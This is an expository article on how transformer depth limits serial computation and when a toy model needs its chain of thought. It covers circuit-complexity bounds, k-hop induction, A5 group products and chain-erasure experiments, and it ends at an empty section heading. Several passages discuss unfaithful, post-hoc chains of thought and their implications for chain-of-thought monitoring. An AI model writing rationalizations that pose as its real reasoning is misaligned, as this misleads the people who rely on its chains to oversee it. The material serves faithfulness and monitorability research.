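# Varying model depth and size to control whether a toy model needs its chain of thought

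## What one forward pass can compute and what writing adds

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and produces one more token. It writes longer text by repeating this step, adding each new token to the input. Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or chain for short, before they answer a question. These steps often raise accuracy on arithmetic, logic and programming problems.

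A chain also reads like an explanation of the answer, but it may not be one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in calling a chain faithful if the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its decision. A chain is a rationalization if it is written as the reason for an answer the model reached another way, even if every line is true. For example, a student who copies the result from the back of the textbook and then fills in correct working has written a rationalization.

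The number of layers in a transformer limits how many sequential steps the network can perform before it must produce a token. If a task requires more steps than that, the model has to write some of them out in its chain of thought. Otherwise, it could answer without one.

### Why researchers use toy models

A toy model is a small transformer that a researcher trains from scratch on data generated by a program. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained a three-layer toy model on modular arithmetic. Commercial language models are far larger, and their training data are mostly secret.

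Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, give the practical case for working at this scale. Their models have about a million parameters and solve puzzles about nested brackets. A program can check every answer exactly, and it can generate so many puzzles that a model almost never gets the same one twice, which rules out memorized answers. Training is also fast enough to repeat many times. The whole study, with more than 1,700 training runs, took little more than a day on one multi-GPU machine.

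Toy models also suit questions about depth because a researcher can change the number of layers and train the model again. Removing half the layers from a finished language model would not show what it would have learned without them.

A drawback of toy models is that they are far too small for natural language, so their chains of thought are strings of symbols. A "rationalization" in a toy model is just a written derivation that did not produce the answer that follows it, with no motive or excuse involved.

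### One forward pass

A forward pass runs the input through all the layers of the network once and produces one token. The number of layers is the depth, L. At each position in the sequence, the network keeps a vector, a list of d numbers, and d is the width. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a width of 512. The toy models of Wang and colleagues and of Valle and Reid both use 128.

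At the start of the pass each vector encodes only a token and its place in the sequence. Every layer then updates every vector in two moves. The first is attention, by which a position gathers material from other positions. It compares a "query" computed from its own vector with a "key" computed from each of the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of what those positions offer. The second move is a small feed-forward network that reworks each vector separately. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write the update of position i roughly as

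$$u_i = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{ATTN}\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = u_i + \mathrm{FF}(u_i).$$

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

Everything that attention reads has the superscript l, so each layer works only with the output of the layer below. All positions update at the same time, and none can use another position's result from the same layer. A result computed at one position in layer 3 is available to other positions in layer 4 at the earliest. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information therefore travels at most L steps within one pass. A thousand-token prompt lets the network work on a thousand positions in parallel, and a larger d gives it more room at each, but the number of dependent stages stays at L. Li and colleagues, among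 others, have proved formal limits of this kind.

"L stages" counts rounds of exchange between positions, which is coarser than counting operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that people disagree on what counts as a layer, and they instead count the elementary operations that must happen one after another. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, they calculate at most 4,490 such operations between one token and the next. Prompt length adds little to this count, because adding up more numbers takes only a few more rounds of addition. Even at the longest input the model accepts, only 120 of the operations depend on input length.

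### Three assignments, solved by layers

Suppose a model is given a prompt of three lines, a=7, b=a and c=b, and must find the value of c. For simplicity, this example assumes that each line occupies one position and that the answer is read from the last position. The vectors then hold the following.

| | Line a=7 | Line b=a | Line c=b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 7 | same as a | same as b |
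| After layer 1 | 7 | 7 | same as a |
| After layer 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In layer 1 the middle line looks up a and finds 7. The last line looks up b at the same moment, too early to find a number there, and comes away with "same as a". Layer 2 finishes the job. A network with a single layer would have to stop at the middle row, with c unresolved. (It could still get by if it copied the only number in sight, which is why real versions of the task include other assignments as distractors.)

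In layer 1, the last line shortened its route even though it found no number. If every line does this, the distance covered doubles with each layer, so three layers can resolve eight assignments, although someone following them by hand would make seven lookups in a row. A task's serial demand is therefore the number of steps that must happen one after another, however much the network does in parallel. This can be well below the number of steps in the obvious solution.

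Trained networks only partly match this picture. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer model on 17-line programs of such assignments, with the answer up to four lookups away. They then replaced internal vectors with vectors from a program that had a different starting number, and checked where the replacement changed the answer. The number moved along the assignments through successive layers, with the first lookup in layers 6 and 7 and the next in layers 7 and 8. For the longest chains, however, they could trace it only part of the way. When the answer was on the first line, the model mostly copied the number straight to the end instead of following the assignments.

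*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner case, a six-layer model that finds the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The first layer joins the two ends of each branch into one vector, and each later layer can climb one branch upward from the goal. With L layers, one climb therefore covers at most L − 1 branches, which is five in this model. When the goal is farther away, the model runs several climbs in parallel from different nodes and merges them. If that fails, it uses a rule of thumb about which nodes are leaves.

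### The same assignments, solved by writing

A model with one layer can also get the answer from the three lines if it is allowed to write. The first pass ends with "same as a" at the last position, and the model writes this as a new line, c=a. In the second pass, the model reads the longer text, looks up a, finds 7, and writes c=7. The one-layer model therefore needs two passes to do what the two-layer model does in one. The written line carries the intermediate result from the first pass to the second, just as the middle row of the table carried it from the first layer to the second in the deeper network.

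Writing a chain of thought requires no change to the network, because the model of Vaswani and colleagues already took its earlier output as further input. If the prompt has n tokens, the first written token is a function of those n, the next a function of n + 1, and so on. A model that writes T tokens therefore runs T passes in sequence, connected by the written tokens, as He and colleagues describe it. Li and colleagues likewise say that without a chain, depth bounds the number of serial computations, and that writing T steps raises the bound to T.

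Each pass also produces vectors that later positions can read, but only in the layer above the one that produced them, so information moves up through the network this way and never back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) stress in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the written token is the only way information from a late layer gets back to an early one. A token can carry little information. In the arithmetic task of Wang and colleagues, the vocabulary has 101 symbols, so one written token carries less than seven bits, while the vector from which the model produced it holds 128 numbers.

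### Needed chains and optional chains

The serial reach of a trained model is the largest number of task steps it completes correctly without writing anything. Depth limits this reach but does not fully determine it. Brinkmann's model spends one of its six layers on preparation, parallel work can let the other layers complete more steps, and training may not find a solution that the layers could implement. Researchers therefore have to measure reach, usually by no-chain accuracy. They train a model to answer immediately, test it the same way, and see how long the problems can get before it fails.

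A chain of thought is needed if the task takes more serial steps than the model can do in one forward pass, and optional otherwise. Whether it is needed therefore depends on both the model and the task. The one-layer network above needs to write the line c=a, but the same line would be optional for a network with two layers.

Retraining large models is infeasible, so researchers test the same model without its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) defines a chain as necessary if the model gives the answer in question with a probability below 0.01 when it has to respond immediately.

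### Need and use

Testing whether a model can answer without its chain of thought shows whether it needs the chain, but not whether its answer depends on the chain it has written.

In the arithmetic task of Wang and colleagues, the model sees an expression such as 2×9−19, writes the intermediate step 18−19, and then writes the result, 96 (all arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96). A model that does this perfectly may compute 96 from the written step, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, or it may ignore the step and compute 96 from the original expression, which they call skip-step reasoning. Both procedures produce the same text and the same score, so we have to alter the step to tell them apart. If we change 18 to 30, a stepwise model answers 11, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

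Researchers also edit the chains of thought of large models to test whether the answer depends on the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted a mistake into one sentence of a chain, let the model continue from there, and recorded how often the final answer changed.

Much of the literature nonetheless fails to distinguish whether a model needs its chain of thought from whether it uses it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a common assumption that if a model gives the same answer with and without a chain, it probably made up the reasoning afterwards. The paper's experiments fit this assumption poorly, because matching answers came mostly from questions on which the model already leaned strongly to one answer, while unfaithful chains were more common where it leaned weakly. The assumption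 is also doubtful in principle, since matching answers are evidence that the model could answer without the chain but don't show whether it used the chain when it had one. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) allows for this when it scores individual steps. It measures the effect of altering a step both with the surrounding steps intact and with them disturbed. A step that makes no difference in the intact chain, because the other steps compensate for it, can still affect the answer when those steps are disturbed.

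Need and use combine in four ways.

| | Altering the steps changes the answer (used) | Altering the steps does not change the answer (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed chain** | The model does part of the computation in the chain. | The model ignores steps it cannot do without, and its accuracy is no better than a single pass allows. |
| **Optional chain** | The model could have answered at once but takes the answer from its steps, mistakes included. | Skip-step reasoning. If the chain poses as the reason for the answer, it is a rationalization. |

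The left-hand column does not guarantee faithfulness. A model has to use its chain of thought for the chain to be faithful, but Korbak and colleagues note that a model could in principle rely on its written tokens while giving them meanings that no reader would recover. The chain could then still mislead a reader.

The distinction between chains of thought that compute an answer and those that rationalize it goes back to two 2025 papers. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues separated tasks that require a chain from tasks that do not. They argued that the known cases of misleading chains came from tasks that do not require one, where the model could settle the answer internally and justify it afterwards. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguished the *necessity* to think out loud from the *propensity* to do so, and criticized existing faithfulness tests for not separating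 the two. Bürger and colleagues have since challenged the distinction, finding that some necessary chains leave out an influence on the answer.

In toy models, this contrast can be tested by adding and removing layers. The hypothesis is that a model can rationalize if it has more depth than its task needs, but not if it has less. The claim about shallow models nearly follows from the architecture, because a network that cannot reach the answer in one pass has no finished answer to rationalize, apart from lucky guesses and shortcuts in the data. A deep model can rationalize, but it may instead take its answer from the steps it writes, and the number of layers alone does not determine which of these behaviors training will produce.

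## Choosing tasks whose number of dependent steps is known

To build one model that must write out its reasoning and another that could do without, an experimenter has to know how many of a task's steps must depend on earlier ones. The number of steps a person would take is a poor guide. Suppose a lamp is off and someone reads out a thousand instructions, each either "flip" or "leave". Most people would keep track of the lamp from one instruction to the next. But the lamp ends up on exactly when the number of flips is odd, so we could count the flips in any order and check whether the total is odd. This task, called parity, therefore has hardly any steps that must depend on earlier ones, even though the obvious solution takes a thousand steps.

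Parity is easy to parallelize because the order of the flips does not matter. Some tasks can be computed in few dependent stages even though each step is defined using the result of the previous one.

### Pointer doubling

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied such a task, which they call k-hop induction. The input is a string of letters. One hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence, and then to the letter just after that. In their example, baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a is in sixth place and a b follows it, so the one-hop answer is b. That b is in seventh place. The most recent b before it is in fourth place and a c follows, so the two-hop answer is c. A third hop has no answer, because there is no earlier c. In symbols, with $X_i$ for the letter in place i,

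$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big),$$

and the answer is the letter in place $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$. The prompt contains every link, unlike a question that chains facts the model memorized in training.

Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that does this in only $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, even though it looks like k lookups in a row. In the first layer, every position copies the letter before it. In the second, every position finds the latest position whose copied letter matches its own letter, and stores that location as a pointer. In the example, position 12 points to 7, and position 7 points to 5. All positions do this at the same time, including many that are not on the path to the answer.

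From the third layer on, the pointers double in length with each layer, as the routes did in the assignment example. In the third layer, position 12 attends to position 7, which holds a pointer to position 5, and copies that pointer. Position 12 now points two hops back, as does every other position that has a two-hop answer. In the fourth layer, each position attends to the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there, which extends its own pointer to four hops.

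| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Eight hops therefore take five layers and sixteen take six. The formula rounds down for numbers in between, so it gives four layers for seven hops. That looks like too few, because doubling alone reaches at most four hops in four layers. The models that Sanford and colleagues trained on strings of 100 symbols also fit the table better than the rounded formula. Four layers did well up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to sixteen, the most they tried. Powers of two are the safest choice because the rounding doesn't affect them.

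The trained models also seem to use the trick. Each layer has several attention heads, attention operations that run in parallel. In a six-layer model working on a 16-hop problem, Sanford and colleagues found a head in layer 1 that attends to the preceding letter, one in layer 2 that attends to the one-hop destination, and one in layer 6 that attends eight hops back.

A transformer with a fixed, small number of layers probably can't handle every number of hops, however cleverly it is designed. Sanford and colleagues show that a cluster of computers exchanging limited messages in rounds can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Computer scientists conjecture that such a cluster needs a number of rounds that grows with log k to tell one ring of k points from two separate rings of k/2 points each. Sanford and colleagues encode the connections of the rings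 as a string in which every two hops move one point along. After k hops the walk has passed k/2 points, so it is back at its start if there are two rings and halfway round if there is one. A transformer that solved k-hop induction in very few layers would therefore let the cluster solve the ring problem in very few rounds. If the conjecture is true, the transformer's depth must grow with log k unless its width times its number of heads grows almost as fast as k. This lower bound matches the construction only in its rate of growth, so it does not rule out a network with, say, half as many layers.

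The number of tokens a model must write does not shrink in the same way, at least in the shallowest networks. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with a chain of thought must write at least k tokens on long strings unless it is very wide.

### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

The depth required for k-hop induction grows slowly with the number of hops. Theorists compare transformers to Boolean circuits to find out which tasks no network of fixed depth can solve. A Boolean circuit is made of simple gates that work on bits, with wires running only forward. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

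TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. The depth must stay the same however long the input is, but the number of gates may grow polynomially with input length. Gates may read any number of bits at once, and they compute AND, OR, NOT or majority. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates let these circuits count, so they can add up a long list of numbers, multiply, divide, sort, and solve parity.

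One forward pass fits inside this class. The weighted averages of attention come down to long sums and divisions, which a circuit with majority gates can do in a fixed number of levels, and the feed-forward step adds only a few levels more. A network with L layers stacks L of these blocks, so if L is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too, however long the prompt. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in 2023 for transformers that store each number with a precision of about log n bits, where n is the input length, and He and colleagues build on their result. (If the precision stays constant as the input grows, the transformer falls into a weaker class without majority gates, and parity becomes hard after all.)

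The class NC¹ lies above TC⁰. Each of its gates reads at most two bits, but the depth may grow with log n. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. Nobody seems to have proved this, even after a year in which researchers solved many old problems in the field. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still calls it a standard conjecture. Some of the results below depend on this conjecture.

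### The ceiling of a task

A task outside TC⁰ is one that no shallow circuit solves on every input. This is less useful for an experiment than it sounds, because a circuit could fail on a few strange inputs and be right on all the rest. He and colleagues therefore ask how often a shallow circuit can be right. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit reaches,

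$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \Pr\big[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\big],$$

where y(x) is the correct answer to a random input x of length n, and $\mathcal{C}_n(d,s)$ is the set of circuits, possibly randomized, with depth at most d and at most $n^s$ gates. The limits d and s have to be fixed in advance. At any single length, a large enough circuit could simply store a table of all the answers, and the ceiling would always be 1.

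He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task is *inherently serial*, a term from Li and colleagues, if every family of shallow circuits gets some input wrong. It is *average-case serial* if the ceiling on shallow circuits' accuracy stays below 1 by some fixed margin once inputs are long enough. It is *maximally serial* if that ceiling quickly approaches the accuracy of guessing as inputs get longer.

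The degree depends on both the rule for the answer and how the experimenter draws the inputs. He and colleagues show this with products of n elements in which, almost always, at most three elements affect the result. A shallow circuit can find those elements by counting and multiply them, so its accuracy is close to 1, even though the same task is maximally serial when all elements are random. A program that pads its puzzles with idle steps would likewise produce puzzles that need fewer dependent steps than they contain.

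The ceiling matters for chains of thought because of He and colleagues' necessity theorem. It states that if we replace the chain any transformer has written with text that does not depend on that chain, such as filler symbols or a repetition of the question, the accuracy of the model's answer is at most the task's ceiling.

The model may have used thousands of forward passes to write its chain, but the replacement discards their output, so they have no influence on the answer. The answer depends only on a simple procedure that produces the replacement text, followed by one forward pass that reads the question and this text. Both are shallow circuits, so together they form a shallow circuit, which by definition cannot exceed the ceiling. This proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so on a maximally serial task no amount of training can produce a model that keeps its accuracy on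 long inputs when someone erases its chain.

Two companion theorems follow from similar reasoning. The first is that if a shallow procedure can closely imitate a model's chains, the model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling by at most the imitation error. This rules out chains of constant length as a way to exceed the ceiling, because a constant number of passes is itself shallow. The second is that one shallow pass must be able to read the answer off the finished chain, because that is how the model produces its answer.

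These limits are all upper bounds. When the ceiling is 1, the necessity theorem allows a model to keep all its accuracy after erasure, but the model may still lose all of it if it has learned to take its answer from the chain. The ceiling must therefore be low for a drop in accuracy after erasure to prove that the chain was needed. He and colleagues expected open-weight language models to do well without their chains on the tasks with a ceiling of 1, but the models' accuracy fell to chance on those tasks too.

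### Multiplying in order

To use the theorem, we need a task with a known ceiling. He and colleagues use the word problem of a finite group. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of an object or the rearrangements of a row of items. The task is to find the single group element that has the same effect as applying n given elements, $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$, in order.

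Five items, ABCDE, can be rearranged with two moves. Move p shifts the items in the first three places one place to the right, with the third item moving to the front. Move q does the same with the last three places. The product p, q, p works out as follows.

| | Start | After first move | After second move | After third move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, p | ABCDE | CABDE | CAEBD | ECABD |
| p, p, q | ABCDE | CABDE | BCADE | BCEAD |

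Both rows contain two p's and one q but end in different arrangements, so counting how many times each move occurs does not give the answer. A model with a chain of thought can write down the arrangement after each move. If each possible arrangement has its own token, the chain for n moves has exactly n tokens, and computing each token takes one multiplication.

Even here, fewer than n steps have to happen in sequence. We can combine the first move with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once, then keep combining the results in pairs. Eight moves take three rounds, and a thousand take ten. This puts the word problem of every finite group in NC¹. Whether a circuit of *constant* depth can solve it depends on the group.

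### Four groups

He and colleagues compare four groups. All the inputs are random, and the ceilings hold for long inputs.

| Group | Elements | Guessing | Ceiling | Degree of seriality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₆₀, adding on a clock with 60 hours | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | not serial |
| A₄ × Z₅, even rearrangements of four items combined with a clock of five hours | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | not serial |
| S₅, all rearrangements of five items | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 | average-case serial |
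| A₅, even rearrangements of five items | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | maximally serial |

A rearrangement is even if it takes an even number of swaps. Both p and q are even, since each takes two.

The order of the elements does not matter in Z₆₀. A shallow circuit adds all the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 60.

Order matters in A₄ × Z₅, but this group is solvable, which means roughly that we can build it up in stages that each involve only counting. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) gives an example of how order can matter in such a task, using sequences of two symbols, a and b, and their inverses. The product keeps a count of the a's, a count of the b's, and a third number that grows by the current count of a's whenever a b arrives. Four a's followed by four b's give 16 for the third number, while the reverse order gives 0. A circuit can still compute the product in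 two stages, first the running counts of a's and then a sum over the b's. Four-layer transformers learned to compute it with about 98% accuracy. For A₄ × Z₅, the first stage narrows the answer to four candidates, and the next determines which one is correct. A model that learns only the first stage and guesses the rest scores 1/4, which is where He and colleagues' models without a chain of thought stopped improving.

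For S₅, a shallow circuit can tell whether the product is an even or odd permutation by counting whether the input has an even or odd number of odd permutations. This eliminates half of the 120 candidates, so guessing among the remaining 60 doubles the circuit's accuracy from 1/120 to 1/60. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as conjectured, the circuit cannot do better on long inputs.

A₅ is a simple group, so we cannot track part of the answer in a smaller group. In S₅ we can, by recording only whether the product is odd or even. David Barrington proved in 1989 that any computation in NC¹ can be rewritten as a product in A₅. A shallow circuit for A₅ would therefore give shallow circuits for everything in NC¹, which is conjectured to be impossible.

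That shows only that a shallow circuit must fail on some inputs. To show that it does no better than guessing on random ones, He and colleagues extend an argument that Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola published in 2013. Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing. Given any product $g_1 \cdots g_n$, draw random elements $r_0, \dots, r_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with $r_{i-1}^{-1} g_i r_i$. When we multiply these out, every r between the first and the last cancels against its own inverse. With three elements, for example, we get

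$$(r_0^{-1} g_1 r_1)(r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2)(r_2^{-1} g_3 r_3) = r_0^{-1}\,(g_1 g_2 g_3)\,r_3,$$

so the answer to the disguised problem reveals the answer to the original. The disguised problem is completely random, whatever the original was, and the circuit has its small advantage on it. We can then run many disguises in parallel and compare how often each answer comes up, which turns the small advantage into near certainty. The result would be a shallow circuit that solves every input, and by Barrington's theorem there should be none. In S₅ the comparison at the end can fail, because a circuit that knows only whether the answer is odd or even already beats guessing without being able to tell the remaining candidates apart.

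These properties make A₅ the cleanest choice for an experiment. Its accuracy ceiling equals the guessing rate, so the theory predicts about 1.7% accuracy for a model with its chain of thought erased. Accuracy clearly above that suggests that the inputs are too short or that the setup leaks information. Random sequences are hard enough, so a program can generate as many problems as needed without searching for difficult cases. Z₆₀ and A₄ × Z₅ also have 60 elements, so they can serve as controls with the same vocabulary, input format and guessing rate. *Tasklets* (2026), a collection of small tests for comparing neural network designs, also includes A₅ products of 128 elements.

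### Depth that grows with the input

For an experimenter who can add layers, it matters less that a fixed depth must eventually fail than how fast the depth has to grow. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a little growth is enough. They construct transformers for any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check by reading from left to right. Tracking a product in A₅ is one example, since the machine only has to remember which of 60 arrangements it has reached. For inputs of length n, their construction takes

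$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, so that each doubling of the length costs four more. The idea is the pairwise combination described above. They give a similar construction for deciding whether a path connects two points of a network, at two layers per doubling.

The formula also gives the maximum input length that a given depth is guaranteed to handle. For 32 layers, the depth of several language models with about seven billion parameters, this is 64 symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107, but they leave out the rounding in their own formula. For 80 layers, the maximum is more than 260,000 symbols.

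Widening a model or letting it write a chain of thought adds computation much less efficiently than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n, or if it can write a chain of about log n tokens. About log n extra layers would be enough for A₅, while a chain has to grow faster than log n, again assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

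### How far to trust the theory

These results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. To check how much this matters, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do, including the one based on TC⁰, with the behavior of trained models on 19 tasks. In the main experiment, they trained four-layer models on up to 65,536 examples, with inputs of 8 to 256 symbols. They counted a task as easy if at least one of five training runs reached 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at the largest size.

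The TC⁰ theory correctly predicted the results on 10 of the 19 tasks. It classifies two tasks as hard, both about finding paths in networks, and the models failed at both. It classifies the other 17 as easy, but the models learned only eight of them. The other theories' predictions of failure were also, on the whole, more accurate than their predictions of success.

K-hop induction was one of the disappointments. For a fixed number of hops the task is in TC⁰, and four layers are enough for four hops by pointer doubling. The models of Altabaa and colleagues learned one hop, managed two only on the shortest inputs, and never learned three. Sanford and colleagues had trained four-layer models to do four hops on strings of 100 symbols. Their training mixed problems with 0 to 16 hops and gave the correct answer at every position of the string, and either of these may have helped the models learn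 pointer doubling. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the difference, since the models of Sanford and colleagues also did fairly well with a few thousand examples.

Results on parity support the same conclusion. Altabaa and colleagues found that their models could not fit even the training examples, although a shallow circuit can easily compute parity. When He and colleagues supplied the correct running result at every position, most of their models learned the task. Failure without a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a task is serial, because the model may have had enough depth but never learned to use it.

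The theory gives good reason to expect that a fixed model will need its chain of thought on A₅ once the products are long enough, but much less reason to expect that a model with enough layers will learn to do without one.

The theorems also don't define "long enough". They describe what happens as inputs grow while the network stays the same, and they give no length at which, say, an eight-layer network must start to fail. The constructions don't give this length either, because they only guarantee that some depth is sufficient. For eight layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's formula guarantees a product of only one element, which involves no multiplication, yet He and colleagues' eight-layer models tracked about 110. An experimenter who has chosen A₅ still has to measure the serial reach at each depth.

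## Varying the number of layers

Two experiments measured how adding layers and retraining a model changes its serial reach. In the first, He and colleagues had models multiply group elements that were all in the prompt. In the second, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), models combined facts memorized in training. Extra layers added far more reach in the first experiment than in the second.

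### Products without a chain

He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers on products in A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements. A shallow circuit should do no better than guessing on these products when the inputs are long. All the models had a width of 512 and eight attention heads per layer. The researchers trained a separate model for each input length from 8 to 256 elements, usually with three runs per setting, and tested each run on 10,000 new products.

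The models without a chain of thought answered in a single forward pass, but they were trained on a target at every position, not just the final answer. Each target was the product of all the elements up to that position, so an input of 64 elements had 64 targets. These targets did not serve as a chain of thought because the model never received them as input, so at position 20 it still had to combine 20 elements in one pass.

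The extra targets were essential. Models trained only on the final answer stayed at the guessing rate on all four groups and at every length, even for eight elements of Z₆₀, which only requires adding eight numbers.

With a target at every position, accuracy did depend on depth. The two-layer models collapsed at 16 elements and the four-layer models at 64, while the eight-layer models still scored 0.886 at 64. He and colleagues also measured each model's serial reach directly, by recording the last position up to which every running product was right at least 90% of the time. As inputs got longer, this reach levelled off at about 8 elements for two layers and about 30 for four. For eight layers, it was about 110.

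| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reach | 8 | 30 | 110 |
| Reach if it grew in proportion to the layers | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reach if every two layers multiplied it by 3.75 | 8 | 30 | about 420 |

Each doubling of the number of layers multiplied the reach by about 3.7. The reach therefore grew faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, since exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor with every added layer. The three values are close to twice the square of the number of layers, which would give 8, 32 and 128, but the theory doesn't predict a square, and many curves fit three points.

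The figure for eight layers is also the least reliable. At 256 elements, the training was too short even for models on the easy groups, so the longest input with a usable result is 128, not far above the estimate of 110. Models trained on 64 elements scored 0.886, just short of the 90% criterion, so they apparently did not track all 64, even though those trained on 128 tracked about 110. With so few runs per setting, one bad run could explain this discrepancy.

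Merrill and Sabharwal measured reach on the same task at seven depths from 6 to 24 layers, also with a width of 512 and a target at every position. With d for the number of layers and n for the reach, the line that best fits their results is

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8,$$

so the reach doubles with every 4.8 layers. This is exponential growth, as the pairwise combination of elements would allow. But the line gives eight layers a reach of only about 31 elements, which the models of He and colleagues managed with four.

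Differences in scoring probably don't explain this gap. Merrill and Sabharwal required 95% accuracy instead of 90%, which shortens the measured reach, but they also counted only the best run at each depth, which lengthens it. They used 100 million training sequences, about 40 times as many as He and colleagues used for their 128-element models. Their models also couldn't learn long products directly, so they started with products of two elements and doubled the length in stages.

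*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports a much shorter reach on S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. A transformer of fixed depth solved products of up to six elements, even with eight times the usual training, and performed at chance from 12 elements on. Reach therefore depends heavily on how a model is trained, so an experimenter can't rely on figures from another paper.

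A model does not always fall to guessing when its inputs are too long for it to solve. In He and colleagues' experiments on S₅, 21 of the 27 four-layer runs at 16 to 128 elements learned the odd-or-even shortcut, which is twice as accurate as guessing. Learning this shortcut also depended on having targets at every position. When the final answer was the only target, models never learned it on inputs of 16 to 64 elements, even after 120,000 steps.

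### The same products with a chain

He and colleagues trained other four-layer models to write out the running product after each element and then give the answer. These models always answered correctly at every length up to 128, about four times the length the same network can handle without a chain of thought.

*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can continue such a chain with only two layers. Suppose the input has five elements, followed by an end marker in sixth place, and the model has written two results, in seventh and eighth place. To write the third result, it needs the second result and the third element. The second result is the token it has just written, so it is already at the current position. To find the third element, the model first has to determine how many results it has written.

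In the first layer, the current position attends to the marker and copies its location, 6. The feed-forward network subtracts this from the current location, 8, and adds one, which gives 3. In the second layer, the position attends to place 3 and copies the element there. The second feed-forward network then combines this element with the previous result.

Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head, and they found it in trained models with two layers and one attention head per layer. In a model trained on parity, every position after the marker attended to the marker in the first layer and to the matching input element in the second. Only the last feed-forward network has to be specific to the task. When they trained a model to copy its input and then retrained only that network on parity, the model solved parity perfectly. On a harder arithmetic task, two-layer models with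 a chain of thought did better than two-layer models without one and one-layer models with one.

The circuit does the same work at step 100 as at step 3, so a model needs only enough layers for one step to write a chain of any length.

To test whether the answer depended on the chain, He and colleagues let the models write their chains and then replaced them with filler symbols, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy on A₅ fell from 1.000 to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Guessing scores 0.0167 on average, and with 10,000 test problems that score typically varies by about 0.0013 in either direction.

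These models had learned by imitating correct chains, which might have tied them to the chain more closely than other training would. He and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own chains and gets a reward for a correct final answer, whatever the chain contains. They gave four-layer models 3,000 steps of imitation on products of 32 elements, which left them well short of perfect. Then they applied 1,500 steps of one of three common algorithms, GRPO, RLOO or PPO. The models finished with an accuracy of 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without. (An earlier attempt started from models that were already perfect. Every try then earned the same reward, so the algorithms had nothing to improve and left the models unchanged.)

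He and colleagues interpret all these drops as the outcome their necessity theorem predicts. This is fair for 128 elements, which is more than four layers can track. But four-layer models without a chain of thought can track about 30 elements, and they collapse only at 64. The chain is therefore optional at 8 and 16 elements, and the 32 elements in the reinforcement learning experiment are close to the models' limit. The theorem does not require a drop at these lengths, yet accuracy still fell to chance, as it did at 128, because of how the models had learned to answer.

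### Optional chains that models still use

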